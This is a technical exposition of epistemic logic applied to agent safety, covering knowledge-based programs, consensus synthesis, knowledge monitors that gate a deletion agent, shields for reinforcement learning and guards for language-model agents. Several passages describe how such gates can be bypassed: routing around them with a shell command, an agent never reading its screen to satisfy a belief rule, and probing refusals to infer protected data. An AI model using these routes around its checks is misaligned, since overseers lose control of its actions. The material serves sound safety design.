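Users of these tools usually write a short program rather than a list of states. A program with 40 yes-or-no variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion, so even an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states may take time exponential in the length of the program. Lomuscio and Raimondi analyse this case for the checkers MCMAS and VerICS in *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*.

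Symbolic methods reduce the problem by representing a set of states with a formula. The formula b, for instance, stands for all the states with a backup, however many there are. Checkers often store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, graphs that merge repeated parts of a formula. This works well when the set has a regular structure, but in the worst case the diagram is about as large as the set. Bounded model checking instead uses a logic solver to check whether a violation can occur within a fixed number of steps. It is good at finding mistakes, but it proves that there are none only if the bound covers everything relevant, as a bound of two steps does in the example.

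The reported successes under realistic conditions still involve small models. Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to analyse consensus protocols and concluded that the approach is feasible "at least on small scale models". They chose protocols whose agents exchange and store limited information, partly because the size of the state space is one of the main influences on running time. If every agent keeps forwarding everything it knows and some agents may lie, each agent's local state grows exponentially with time.

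For larger systems, an engineer can check a simpler model that merges states, though this may create runs that the real system does not have. Merging is safe for G(delete → K_a b) as long as the simpler model keeps every real run and does not change the agent's observations or the facts *delete* and b, because extra runs cannot hide a violation of this rule. Extra runs can hide a violation of G ¬K_a m, so the same simplification is not safe for that rule.

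## Writing a knowledge-based program and turning it into an executable one

A model checker needs a finished agent. A designer who has only the rule can start from the other end, by writing down what the agent should do depending on what it knows, and then looking for an ordinary program that behaves that way. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, study programs of this kind, whose tests may ask what an agent knows. For the deletion agent at time 2, one line is enough:

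> if K_a b then delete else wait

No computer can run this line as it stands, because K_a b is a statement about all the runs of the system, not a variable in the agent's memory. The designer has to replace it with a test on the local state, such as "has 'done' appeared on the screen?". The right test depends on the context: the possible initial states, the behaviour of the environment, the effects of each action, and any assumptions that exclude runs. In the example, the job may succeed or fail, the network may lose the message, a deletion removes the volume but not the backup, and no assumption excludes any run.

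### Guessing a program and checking it

To evaluate K_a b, we need to know which runs are possible. But the possible runs depend on the agent's actions, which in the program depend on K_a b.

The solution is to guess an ordinary program, generate all its runs in the context, and evaluate the knowledge tests in the resulting system. The ordinary program is an implementation if, at every point, it takes the action that the knowledge-based program requires.

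At time 2 the agent has either seen "done" or seen only blank screens, and in either case it can delete or wait, so there are four deterministic programs to try.

| Candidate | Action after "done" | Action after blanks only | Implementation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never delete | wait | wait | no: it waits when K_a b is true |
| Delete after "done" | delete | wait | yes |
| Delete after blanks only | wait | delete | no: both actions are wrong |
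| Always delete | delete | delete | no: it deletes when K_a b is false |

The circularity causes no problem here because a deletion at time 2 changes neither the backup nor anything the agent has seen so far. In all four systems, K_a b is therefore true after "done" and false after blanks.

The same line has different implementations in different contexts. If the agent's local state is only the time and the current screen, K_a b is false at time 2 in every run, and the implementation is "never delete". If the backup service can send "done" after a failed job, the implementation is again "never delete", even for an agent that remembers everything. Since whatever an agent knows is true, the designer can prove once that the knowledge-based program is safe in every context.

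### Programs with no implementation and programs with two

van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, a set of lecture slides, gives a tiny program that has no implementation. A bit x starts at 0, the agent can see it, and only the agent can change it. The program is "if you know that x will never be set, set x":

> if K_a ¬F x then set x

While x is 0, the agent always has the same local state, so there are two candidates.

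- Suppose the agent sets x. Then x is set in the only run, so the agent does not know that x will never be set. The test is false, and the agent should have left x alone.
- Suppose it leaves x alone. Then x is never set in the only run, and the agent knows this. The test is true, and the agent should have set x.

If the program is changed to "if you know that x will be set, set x", or "if K_a F x then set x", both candidates are implementations. An agent that sets x knows that x will be set, so the condition holds and it is right to set x, while an agent that leaves x alone knows that x will not be set, so the condition fails and it is right to do nothing.

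Rules that look sensible can have the same problem. Suppose agents a and c each control one of two copies of a dataset. Both can see that the two copies exist, and they must act at the same moment without communicating. To save space, their company gives both the program "if you know that at least one copy will survive, delete yours; otherwise keep it". If either agent keeps its copy, a copy survives and both agents know it, so both should have deleted theirs. If both delete, no copy survives, so both should have kept theirs. The program therefore has no implementation. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, describe a picnic with the same structure, where Alice and Bob each bring cheese if they know that there will be wine, and otherwise bring wine.

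If the company writes "the other copy" instead of "at least one copy", the program has two implementations. In the first, a deletes and c keeps; in the second, c deletes and a keeps. Each is safe on its own, but if one engineer builds agent a from the first and another builds agent c from the second, both agents delete and the data are lost.

These programs all refer to the future. A program about the present can also have two implementations if the agent has no clock. In another example from van der Meyden's slides, a robot drifts along a track towards a goal region, positions 2 to 4, moving at most one position per step. Its sensor is wrong by at most 1, and its local state is only the current reading. The robot should halt when it knows it is in the goal region.

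One implementation halts only at a reading of 3, which can come only from positions 2, 3 and 4. This robot may drift through the whole goal region without ever reading 3, so a reading of 4 could also come from position 5, and the robot correctly does not halt at that reading. Another implementation halts at readings of 3, 4 or 5. Every possible reading at position 4 is one of these, so this robot never gets past position 4, and a reading of 4 or 5 now guarantees that it is in the goal region. Both robots halt only in the goal region, but only the second is certain not to pass through the region without halting.

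### When there is exactly one implementation

Fagin and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a knowledge-based program to generate exactly one system. As van der Meyden's slides state it, there are three requirements:

- The tests contain no temporal operators.
- Every finite history that a program and the environment can produce continues in some permitted run.
- Whenever the agent does not know a fact that the program tests, the fact is false at some point that has the same local state and is no later than the present.

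An agent that can tell the time always meets the last requirement, because points with the same local state then have the same time. (Different ordinary programs can still generate the one system, but they differ only in wording or at local states that never occur.)

The proof builds the system one step at a time. For an agent with a clock, the context fixes the points at time 0, and these determine the results of all the knowledge tests at time 0. The tests determine the actions, the actions determine the possible points at time 1, and so on. This construction fails for the robot because what it knows now depends on where it could be later with the same reading.

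The requirement about finite histories allows assumptions such as "every message eventually arrives", as long as the network can still deliver a late message. It rules out the easy mistake of assuming that the deletion rule keeps data safe and therefore leaving out every run in which data are destroyed. Under that assumption, "delete after 'done'" is still an implementation, but so is the reckless program "always delete". Its failed run destroys the data and is therefore left out, and in the two remaining runs there is always a backup and the agent always knows it.

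When a program does not meet the three requirements, finding an implementation may require a search. Under observational semantics, a candidate assigns yes or no to each observation for each knowledge test, so a single test with 30 possible observations has about a billion candidates. Huang and van der Meyden report that deciding whether an implementation exists is NP-complete if the tests have no temporal operators and the input lists all the system's states. (NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.) They prove that the problem stays NP-hard for one fixed program with a single agent, when only the environment grows. If the tests use LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete, mainly because checking LTL formulas is already that hard. If the input describes the states compactly, through variables and formulas, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and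 checking a single candidate may take exponential time.

### Acting as soon as the agent knows

An agent that never deletes anything satisfies G(delete → K_a b), but it does not implement "if K_a b then delete else wait". The knowledge-based program requires the agent to delete exactly when it knows there is a backup, so it also rules out agents that are too cautious. This fault occurs in practice. Huang and van der Meyden cite a protocol for keeping computer memory caches consistent in which agents fail to act on knowledge they have.

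They also study what a designer can do when an exact implementation is too hard to find or does not exist. The designer can ask for a test that is true *only* when the agent knows the fact, but that need not be true every time the agent knows it. Such a test always exists, since "false" is one, so the task is to find one that is true as often as possible.

Their method fills in the tests one at a time. For each test, it evaluates the agent's knowledge in a larger system that contains the runs of every possible choice for the tests still open. If the agent knows a fact there, it also knows it in the final system, because removing runs does not destroy knowledge of this kind. In the example with two copies of the dataset, suppose we start with agent a. Agent c might delete its copy, so a does not know that a copy will survive, and a keeps its own. Then c knows that a's copy will survive and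 deletes its own. The company ends up with one copy, although the original program had no implementation. If we had started with c, the roles would be reversed, so both agents must use the result of the same calculation.

How soon an agent can act also depends on what others tell it. In theoretical work on consensus, agents usually send each other everything they know in every round, which allows the earliest possible decisions but requires very large messages. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023), in *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, reported that a standard version of this exchange requires on the order of n⁴t² bits for n agents, of which up to t may fail. They therefore introduced a more practical notion of optimality. A protocol is optimal for a given exchange of information if no other protocol with the same exchange always decides at least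 as early and sometimes earlier.

### Finding the earliest decision automatically

Alpturer and colleagues used the model checker MCK to look for such protocols. The task is again consensus: the non-faulty agents must agree on a value that some agent started with, and in the simultaneous version they must also decide in the same round. As with any simultaneous action, this calls for a form of common knowledge, and the knowledge-based program is:

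> Wait until, for some value v, you believe it is common belief among the non-faulty agents that some agent started with v. Then decide on the smallest such v.

Here, "believe" means what it did for agents that may be faulty. An agent believes a statement when it knows that, if it is not faulty, the statement is true.

The study covers two kinds of failure. An agent that crashes sends some of its messages in the round when it crashes and none afterwards. An agent with sending omissions receives everything but may fail to send any of its messages. For each exchange of information, MCK checked whether a published protocol decides as soon as the knowledge test is true. It also synthesised an implementation by filling in blanks that stood for the knowledge tests. Exactly one implementation exists because the agents have a clock and the tests have no temporal operators.

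The simplest exchange comes from FloodSet, a protocol in Nancy Lynch's textbook. In every round each agent sends all the values it has seen, and at time t + 1 it decides on the smallest. For three agents and at most one crash, MCK filled in the tests for time 1 with "false" and the test for value v at time 2 with "v is among the values received". These results agree with the textbook.

For three agents and up to two crashes, the agents wait until time 3 under the textbook rule, but checking with MCK showed that they can decide at time 2. By then, either some round has passed without a new crash, so all the survivors have the same set of values, or one agent has crashed in each round and the only survivor has nobody left to agree with. In the cases MCK could check, the earliest decision came at time n − 1 if t is at least n − 1, and at time t + 1 otherwise. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus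 with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) then proved this for any number of agents.

When the agents also count messages, MCK adds only one case to the condition it synthesises, the one described earlier in which an agent that hears only from itself can decide at once. Hearing from one other agent is not enough, because that agent must decide in the same round and may not have noticed the crashes.

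In the knowledge-based program for the eventual version, where agents may decide at different times, an agent decides on 0 if it started with 0 or knows that somebody has decided on 0, and on 1 if it knows that nobody is deciding on 0. In the smallest exchange, agents send a message only when they decide, so an agent that hears of no 0 must wait until time t + 1 before it decides on 1. In a slightly larger exchange, undecided agents that started with 1 also report this in every round, and an agent can decide on 1 at time m if it has just received more than n − m such reports. This is enough because a 0 that is still spreading at time m must have passed through m agents that have already decided on it, and none of them would have sent a report.

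The table covers agents that may crash. It gives the largest cases that MCK finished within ten minutes and their running times. All the exchanges also include the time.

| Exchange | What each agent stores | Largest case checked | Largest case synthesised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FloodSet | values seen | 6 agents, 1 crash (1 min 13 s) | 5 agents, 2 crashes (2 min 42 s) |
| FloodSet with a count | also the number of messages in the latest round | 4 agents, 4 crashes (28 s) | 4 agents, 2 crashes (2 min 1 s) |
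| FloodSet with two counts | also the count from the round before | 3 agents, 3 crashes (4 min 24 s) | not reported |
| Dwork–Moses | sets of agents known to be faulty, and whether anyone started with 0 | 2 agents, 2 crashes (0.6 s) | not reported |
| Smallest eventual exchange | own value and decision, latest decision heard | not reported | 3 agents, 3 crashes (2 min 58 s) |
| Larger eventual exchange | also the number of reports of a 1 | not reported | 2 agents, 2 crashes (4 s) |

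The limit is abrupt, and some cases that missed the ten-minute deadline were still running after two days. MCK stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which tend to work with 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables, and every additional agent adds variables and messages. Checking only that a protocol is correct is much easier than checking that it decides as early as possible. For the Dwork–Moses protocol with five agents and up to four crashes, a logic solver checked the purely temporal requirements in about two minutes.

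Small cases were still enough to find an improvement on a textbook protocol. Alpturer and colleagues recommend synthesising a condition for a few agents, guessing the general pattern, checking the guess on slightly larger cases and then proving it by hand. The later proofs cover cases well beyond what MCK could handle. For example, if up to four of ten agents may crash, and three crash in the first round before sending anything, FloodSet waits until time 5. Crashes delay a decision most when they come one per round, so two of the three are "wasted", and the Dwork–Moses protocol can decide at time 3. Its agents work this out by sending sets of crashed agents. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues designed a protocol in which agents send only an estimate of the number of wasted crashes and decide at most one round later than in Dwork–Moses.

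Acting as soon as the agent knows does not always give the fastest protocol. The proof of optimality for simultaneous decisions assumes that agents' messages do not depend on their decisions. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) gives an example with sending omissions in which the knowledge-based program does not yield an optimum protocol. In that example, what faulty agents do after discovering their own faults can affect how soon the others decide.

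### Using knowledge-based programs as plans

A single agent can often run a knowledge-based program without anyone compiling it first. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains* (Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues, 2020) uses Minesweeper as an example. The player has to clear a board without clicking a mine, and each cleared square shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. The program is "until you know that you have finished, click every square that you know has no mine".

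The agent keeps its information set, updates it after each action and observation, and evaluates the program's tests against it. This is not circular because the tests concern the present, and the information set after a given history does not depend on the rest of the program.

The alternative is an explicit policy, which gives the next action directly from the observations. It needs no reasoning while the agent runs, but it may have to distinguish a huge number of histories. Zanuttini and colleagues prove this with a family of planning problems based on 3-SAT, a hard problem that asks whether some choice of truth values makes a logical formula true. The agent first observes which clauses the formula contains. Before a deadline, it must then either set the variables so that the formula is true or correctly declare that this is impossible. A short knowledge-based program is enough. It goes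 through the variables in turn, setting each to true if the formula could still be true with that setting, and to false otherwise. An explicit policy that was both short and quick to run would give a fast way to solve 3-SAT for formulas of each size, so under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such policy exists.

The agent must do more computation to run the shorter program. Choosing the next action can require several calls to a logic solver, though the number of calls grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Verifying that the program always reaches its goal is also harder. Lang and Zanuttini (2012) show in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* that, for programs without loops, this verification problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above the corresponding problem for explicit policies. With loops, it is EXPSPACE-complete.

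Part of the reason is that a short program can run for a very long time. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 possible information sets, and Lang and Zanuttini construct a short program that steps through all of them before it stops. That is 255 information sets for n = 3 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6, which would take almost 600 years at a billion per second. An ordinary program of similar length could not run nearly as long without repeating itself, because it can branch only on the values of its variables.

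Designers can combine the two forms. Zanuttini and colleagues suggest sending a short knowledge-based program to an exploring robot over a slow connection and letting the robot expand it into an explicit policy, perhaps only for the next few steps.

### Applying the methods to learned agents

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the local state. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token needs 17 yes-or-no variables. The 200 variables that MCK can manage would hold 11 tokens, whereas a deployed agent's context may hold 100,000 or more.

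Synthesis also needs a program with a placeholder for the knowledge test, which a designer can replace with a concrete condition such as "'done' has appeared". A learned agent has no such placeholder because its behaviour comes from its weights. Training can make the agent more likely to act as though it tested this condition, but the agent implements the knowledge-based program only if its action is right at every local state that can occur.

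A more promising approach is to apply the methods only to a small part of the system. The designer can put the delete command in an ordinary program that stores whether "done" has arrived, and model the learned agent as a component that may request anything at any time. If the model also covers everything the environment can do, it includes all the runs of the real system and more, so if the small program knows b in the model, it also knows b in reality. In the running example, the extra runs do not prevent the program from knowing b, because the learned agent cannot affect whether the backup exists. If the agent could delete backups, the model would include runs in which it does so unnoticed, and the small program might never know that a backup still exists. The designer would then have to restrict the agent's access to the backups, or have the small program check for one immediately before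 each deletion.

Systems with several learned agents are harder still. In the consensus protocols, an agent can draw conclusions from a missing message because it knows the program that the others run. If one of the others is a learned agent, retraining it may change which messages it sends and when. A test that was correct for the old version may then be wrong, even though the agent that relies on the test has not changed.

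## Enforcing the knowledge test while the agent runs

A learned agent can be restricted to requesting deletions, while a small program in front of the storage system, the gate, decides whether to carry them out. The gate reads everything the agent observes, tracks which system states are still possible, and executes a deletion only if a backup exists in all of them. The agent can then be wrong about the backup without destroying any data.

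The gate cannot protect the volume if the agent can reach it another way, for instance with a shell command that wipes the disk. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) requires every route to a side effect to pass through the same gate, a condition it calls complete mediation. It also requires the evidence for an action to be tied to a particular snapshot of the system, so that an agent cannot act on a stale check. In the formal model, an agent tests its knowledge and acts at the same point, but in a real system the backup could expire between the test and the deletion. The gate therefore has to lock the backup until the deletion is complete, or verify that the backup will last that long.

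### Building the knowledge monitor

The gate tracks the possible states with a knowledge monitor, an automaton that reads the agent's observations and outputs whether the agent now knows a given fact. Bollig builds it with the same subset construction that a model checker uses. Building the whole automaton in advance can take exponential space, but a monitor that computes each set of possible states as it runs stores only the current set. It updates this set after each observation and, when the agent requests a deletion, checks whether b holds in every remaining state.

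In the running example, the monitor passes through these sets:

| Time | Screens so far | Possible states | Verdict on b | Allow deletion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | blank | s₀ (job succeeded), f₀ (job failed) | unknown | no |
| 1 | blank, "done" | d₁ (message delivered) | true | yes |
| 1 | blank, blank | l₁ (message lost), f₁ (job failed) | unknown | no |
| 2 | blank, "done", blank | d₂ | true | yes |
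| 2 | blank, blank, blank | l₂, f₂ | unknown | no |

The verdict is "true" if b holds in every remaining state, "false" if b holds in none of them, and "unknown" otherwise. "False" never occurs here, because a blank screen could always mean that the network lost the message. On a reliable network, a blank screen at time 1 would leave only f₁, so the verdict would be "false". The gate blocks the deletion whether the verdict is "false" or "unknown", but the agent has more reason to keep looking for evidence when it is "unknown".

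Bollig proves that the verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent when they concern the run as a whole, as in "the job succeeded at time 0". A verdict about the present can change, so if backups expire, the gate has to evaluate b again at each request instead of relying on an earlier "true".

The gate can also fail when the agent observes something that the model does not allow. Suppose "done" appears for the first time at time 2. No state fits, so the information set is empty, and b holds in every state of the set because there are none. A gate that applied the definition literally would then allow the deletion, even though its model had turned out to be wrong. Bollig's correctness proof covers only observations that the system can produce, so a real gate needs an extra test that blocks every deletion once the set is empty.

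The monitor's memory is separate from the agent's. If a language model loses the word "done" when its software compacts the context, the monitor still allows the deletion. This is safe because the monitor knows that there is a backup, even though the agent may no longer know it.

### Testing in advance whether the agent can ever know

A gate that never allows a deletion is safe but useless, so the designer should find out before deployment whether the monitor can ever output "true". Engineers who look for hidden faults in machines study the same problem under the name diagnosability. In its most general form, it requires that whenever an event e occurs, the agent eventually knows that it has occurred:

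> G(e → F K_a P e)

Bollig illustrates this with four small systems. In all of them, the observer sees p at every step before any error and cannot see the error e itself. The systems differ in what the observer sees from the error onwards.

| System | Observations from the error onwards | When the observer knows of the error | Formula holds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S₃ | nothing at the step of the error, then p forever | immediately | yes |
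| S₁ | p at the step of the error and the next step, then r forever | after two steps | yes |
| S₄ | p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | eventually, with no limit on the delay | yes |
| S₂ | p forever | never | no |

For the deletion agent, the event is the success of the backup job. Like the duty to find out, the formula is false in the running example because of the lost run. Suppose the company changes the backup service so that it keeps repeating its message after a successful job. What this achieves depends on the network:

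- If at least one of any ten consecutive copies arrives, the agent knows of the backup within a fixed time, as in S₁.
- If a copy always arrives eventually but the delay has no limit, the agent is in the position of the observer in S₄.
- If the network can lose every copy, the formula is still false, although in practice the agent will usually learn of the backup.

A designer may be content with the last case, which passes a weaker test. A requirement is monitorable if, after every possible sequence of observations, some continuation leads to the verdict "true" or "false". This holds with repeated messages, because "done" may always arrive later. It fails without them because, after a blank screen at time 1, no later observation can distinguish the lost run from the failed one. The monitor then outputs "unknown" forever, and the gate never lets the agent act. Such a sequence of observations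 is called "ugly" in the literature.

If the designer sets a maximum delay of D steps, the test takes only polynomial time. It fails exactly when e occurs in one run and another run looks the same until D steps after e, but e has still not occurred in the second run by then. A checker can find such pairs of runs by searching pairs of states, as it does for the deletion rule.

Bollig also proves that a system passes this test if and only if some alarm computed from the observations reports every e within D steps and is never false. The knowledge monitor is one such alarm. If the system fails the test, replacing the monitor with a neural network that reads the same screens will not help, because in some run the network will either allow a deletion without a backup or block one for more than D steps after the backup was made.

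If a single observer can always recognise success within a bounded time, it can also recognise failure within a bounded time. For example, if a "done" message always appears within D steps of a job succeeding, an agent that has seen no such message can conclude that no job succeeded D or more steps ago.

### Shields for learning agents

For the deletion agent, waiting is always safe. In many other tasks, a step that is harmless in itself can leave the agent with only actions that risk disaster. A shield can block such steps, which is especially useful during reinforcement learning, because the agent has to learn what actions do by trying them.

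*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields from information sets, which it calls belief supports. An information set is "winning" if the agent has a strategy from there that never enters a bad state and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield tracks the current information set and allows an action only if the resulting information set will also be winning, whatever the agent observes next.

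To compute the shield, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that the real system lacks, for the same reason that extra runs cannot hide a violation of the deletion rule.

If the only requirement is that no data be lost, the deletion agent's shield is the same as the knowledge test. Adding a goal makes the shield stricter. Suppose the agent should also eventually delete every volume that has a backup, the service repeats its messages, and each copy has some chance of arriving. The shield then also stops the agent from muting notifications. Muting them loses no data, but the agent could never learn enough afterwards to delete anything.

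Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states. In one of them, Obstacle, the agent does not know exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it, and sees only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes. On average over the six worlds, an unshielded agent broke the safety requirement in 3,153 of 5,000 episodes during training and in 1,023 after training, while shielded agents never broke it.

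Giving the agent its information set as an extra input was not enough to make it safe. In one episode of Obstacle, an unshielded agent with this input estimated the value of moving south at 784 and of moving west at 733. Moving south was better from most of the cells where the agent might have been, but risked a collision from the others. It moved south twice and crashed. The shield would have prevented this because it blocks a move that is unsafe from any cell the agent might be in, even an unlikely one.

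Training with a shield also does not remove the need for one afterwards. When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off suddenly after 1,000 episodes, they counted 1,867 violations during training and 502 after it. Phasing the shield out instead reduced these to 27 and 5. The agent had learned most of what the shield enforced, but without the shield it was no longer guaranteed to avoid violations.

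The number of possible information sets limits the size of the problems this approach can handle. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the world into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each, and allows an action only if all of these shields allow it. In a pursuit task with 49,235 states, a single shield was not ready after 100,000 seconds, while the smaller shields took 4,601 seconds. The paper describes the overall gain as two orders of magnitude, but in its reported state counts, the largest world that could be shielded this way is only about five times the size of the largest that a single shield could handle. There were again no violations, but agents using the smaller shields succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% under a single shield.

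Noisy perception is a more basic difficulty. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) retested the 2022 shield on agents whose sensors sometimes misreport the state. They made the observations noisier or less informative in two of the earlier grid worlds, Obstacle and Refuel.

| Environment | States | Possible observations | Result with the information-set shield |
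| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 82 | 82 | 97–99% of runs safe, none stuck |
| TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on the ground by camera) | 16 | 16 | no winning information set, so almost every run is blocked from the first step |
| Obstacle (crossing a grid with traps) | 50 | 3 | 98–99% of runs stuck |
| Refuel (crossing a grid with limited fuel) | 344 | 29 | too many information sets to compute |

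TaxiNet is by far the smallest of these environments, and its problem comes from perception rather than size. The neural network that reads the camera image can confuse many positions with one another, and one rare confusion is enough to keep a state in the information set. Scarbro and Mangal point out that the shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001.

The paper's own shield uses ranges of probabilities estimated from data. It kept more TaxiNet runs moving, but at its safest setting 25.5% of runs still failed and 21.5% got stuck. On Obstacle, 6% failed and 80% got stuck. This shield lets an agent act when it knows only that its action is probably safe.

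### Guards for language-model agents

A shield needs a list of the system's states and transitions, which would be hard to write for a company's databases, mailboxes and customers. Guards for language-model agents usually consult a record of the system instead.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes EPLA, an architecture for teams of agents and the proposal closest to a knowledge rule. A language model proposes an action in a fixed format, and a "Symbolic Guard" permits it only if its precondition holds in an exact symbolic state, without relying on the language model's summary of that state. The precondition may concern what an agent knows. In the paper's example, three agents each start with one secret, and agent a may call agent b only if a does not yet know b's secret. The guard permits the first call,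 after which both agents know both secrets, so it denies a second call.

Nasiri and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always evaluate such preconditions if no knowledge operator contains another. This covers "a knows that b has c's secret" but not "a knows that b knows that c has d's secret". They also let agents assign probabilities to possible histories, and define knowing something as assigning it probability one. Changing the probabilities of the histories then doesn't affect the guard's decision, as long as none becomes zero. The results apply only to agents that exchange secrets in pairs, and the paper reports no implementation.

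In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built and tested a guard that checks every tool call before it runs, using a trusted snapshot of the company's data and a journal of earlier events. Its rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring an agent to look up a flight before cancelling it. The guard blocks a call if information needed for the check is missing. Sankar and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the guard's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof assumes that the snapshot is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the guard.

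On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, five language models without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the company's data, and with the guard they made none. The models completed 72.7% of the tasks without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that is not statistically significant.

In a separate test, attackers tried to make the agents misuse their tools. The guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. Task completion fell mainly because Sankar and colleagues gave the agents no permission to change data in this test. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the agents still completed about 75% of them, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

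*HASTE* (2026) includes a guard with a simpler test. The guard blocks any action with side effects unless the agent has made at least one read-only call since the user's last message. It also requires the action's important details, such as recipients and amounts, to appear in the results of those calls.

The deletion rule shows how these guards differ in what they check. Suppose the agent has seen only blank screens, looks up the volume's size, and then requests a deletion.

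| What the guard checks | Lost run (backup exists) | Failed run (no backup) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether b holds in every state that fits the agent's observations (knowledge monitor) | blocks | blocks |
| Whether a trusted snapshot shows a backup (possible with the guard of Sankar and colleagues) | allows | blocks |
| Whether the agent has looked up the volume (also possible with that guard) | allows | allows |
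| Whether the agent has made a recent read-only call that mentions the volume (*HASTE*) | allows | allows |

The last two tests check whether the agent has looked at something, but not whether what it saw rules out a missing backup. They may still prevent careless mistakes, but they rely on the language model to draw the right conclusion. A better test of past events would check whether the trusted journal contains the message "done". In the running example, the journal contains it exactly when an agent with perfect recall knows that the backup exists.

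A trusted snapshot, where available, is the best basis for the deletion rule because it prevents every harmful deletion without blocking the harmless one in the lost run. But using it can break a rule that requires the agent not to know something. Suppose the agent must not learn which volumes contain medical records, and the guard blocks deletion of only those volumes. The agent can then identify them by requesting deletions and seeing which fail. A knowledge monitor that reads only what the agent observes avoids this problem, since an agent with perfect recall could have predicted every refusal.

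## Setting a probability threshold for acting

A knowledge monitor blocks a deletion if even one possible run has no backup, however unlikely that run is. Suppose a faulty backup service sends "done" after one in a thousand failed jobs. The agent then never knows that a backup exists, so a gate that enforces G(delete → K_a b) never allows a deletion. Most real systems have rare faults like this. An analyst who leaves them out of the model is in effect giving them a probability of zero.

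Agents that write and run their own programs face a further limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and only those, if what makes a program dangerous is the function it computes. A guard for such an agent must either let some dangerous programs through or block some harmless ones. (A small finite model like the backup example escapes this limit, because a checker can visit every state.)

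When certainty is out of reach, a designer can require the agent to be confident enough instead.

### Degree of belief

Suppose the backup job succeeds with probability 0.9, and the network loses a message with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. Each run then has a probability.

| Run | Probability | Belief in b at time 0 | Belief in b from time 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delivered | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
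| lost | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| failed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

An agent's degree of belief in φ, written β_a(φ), is the probability of φ given the agent's local state. After a blank screen at time 1, the agent is in either the lost run or the failed run. These have a total probability of 0.19, and the one with a backup has probability 0.09, so the agent's belief in b is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. Zamir and Moses use this definition, which assumes that agents can tell the time, so that no local state occurs twice in a run.

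If the agent knows φ, its degree of belief in φ is 1. The converse holds when the system has finitely many runs, all with positive probability, but it can fail when there are infinitely many runs. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin forever has a degree of belief of 1 that heads will come up eventually, but does not know it, because a run with only tails is possible.

With the faulty backup service, the agent believes b with probability about 0.9999 after "done", but it does not know b. This figure comes from the analyst's model, and a learned agent's stated confidence may be quite different.

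Sometimes no sensible probability is available, for instance when an attacker decides whether to suppress the message. In such cases, Zamir and Moses compute beliefs separately for each set of choices the attacker could make. A cautious designer can then require the agent to meet the threshold under every set.

### A threshold on the average or at every action

An agent that always deletes the volume at time 2 obeys the rule "when the agent deletes the volume, a backup exists with probability at least 0.9", because a backup exists for 90% of its deletions. But in 19% of runs, it deletes the volume while assigning a probability of only 0.47 to a backup existing.

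The rule sets a threshold on the average over all deletions, so well-founded deletions can make up for reckless ones. A stricter rule sets the threshold at every action:

> G(delete → β_a(b) ≥ 0.9)

Criminal courts use the stricter kind. A judge may convict only when strongly convinced that the defendant in this case is guilty, and sound verdicts in other cases do not excuse a weakly supported one.

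An agent can get around the stricter rule by never looking at its screen. Its belief is then still 0.9 at time 2, so the rule allows it to delete in every run. It destroys the same data as the agent that looks and then always deletes, but only the second agent breaks the rule. The designer can close this loophole by computing the belief from everything that appeared on the screen, whether or not the agent read it.

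### How belief relates to success

In Zamir and Moses's firing protocol, Alice and Bob should fire together, and when Alice fires, Bob must fire too with probability at least 0.95. The network loses each message with probability 0.1. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if at least one arrives, which happens with probability 0.99. Before firing, he sends her a "yes" or a "no", but she fires regardless of what she hears.

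| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob fires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "no" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

If Alice receives no reply, her belief that Bob will fire stays at 0.99, because Bob always replies and a missing reply only means that the network lost it. The protocol succeeds with probability 0.99, well above the requirement, even though in 0.9% of cases Alice fires when she is certain that Bob will not.

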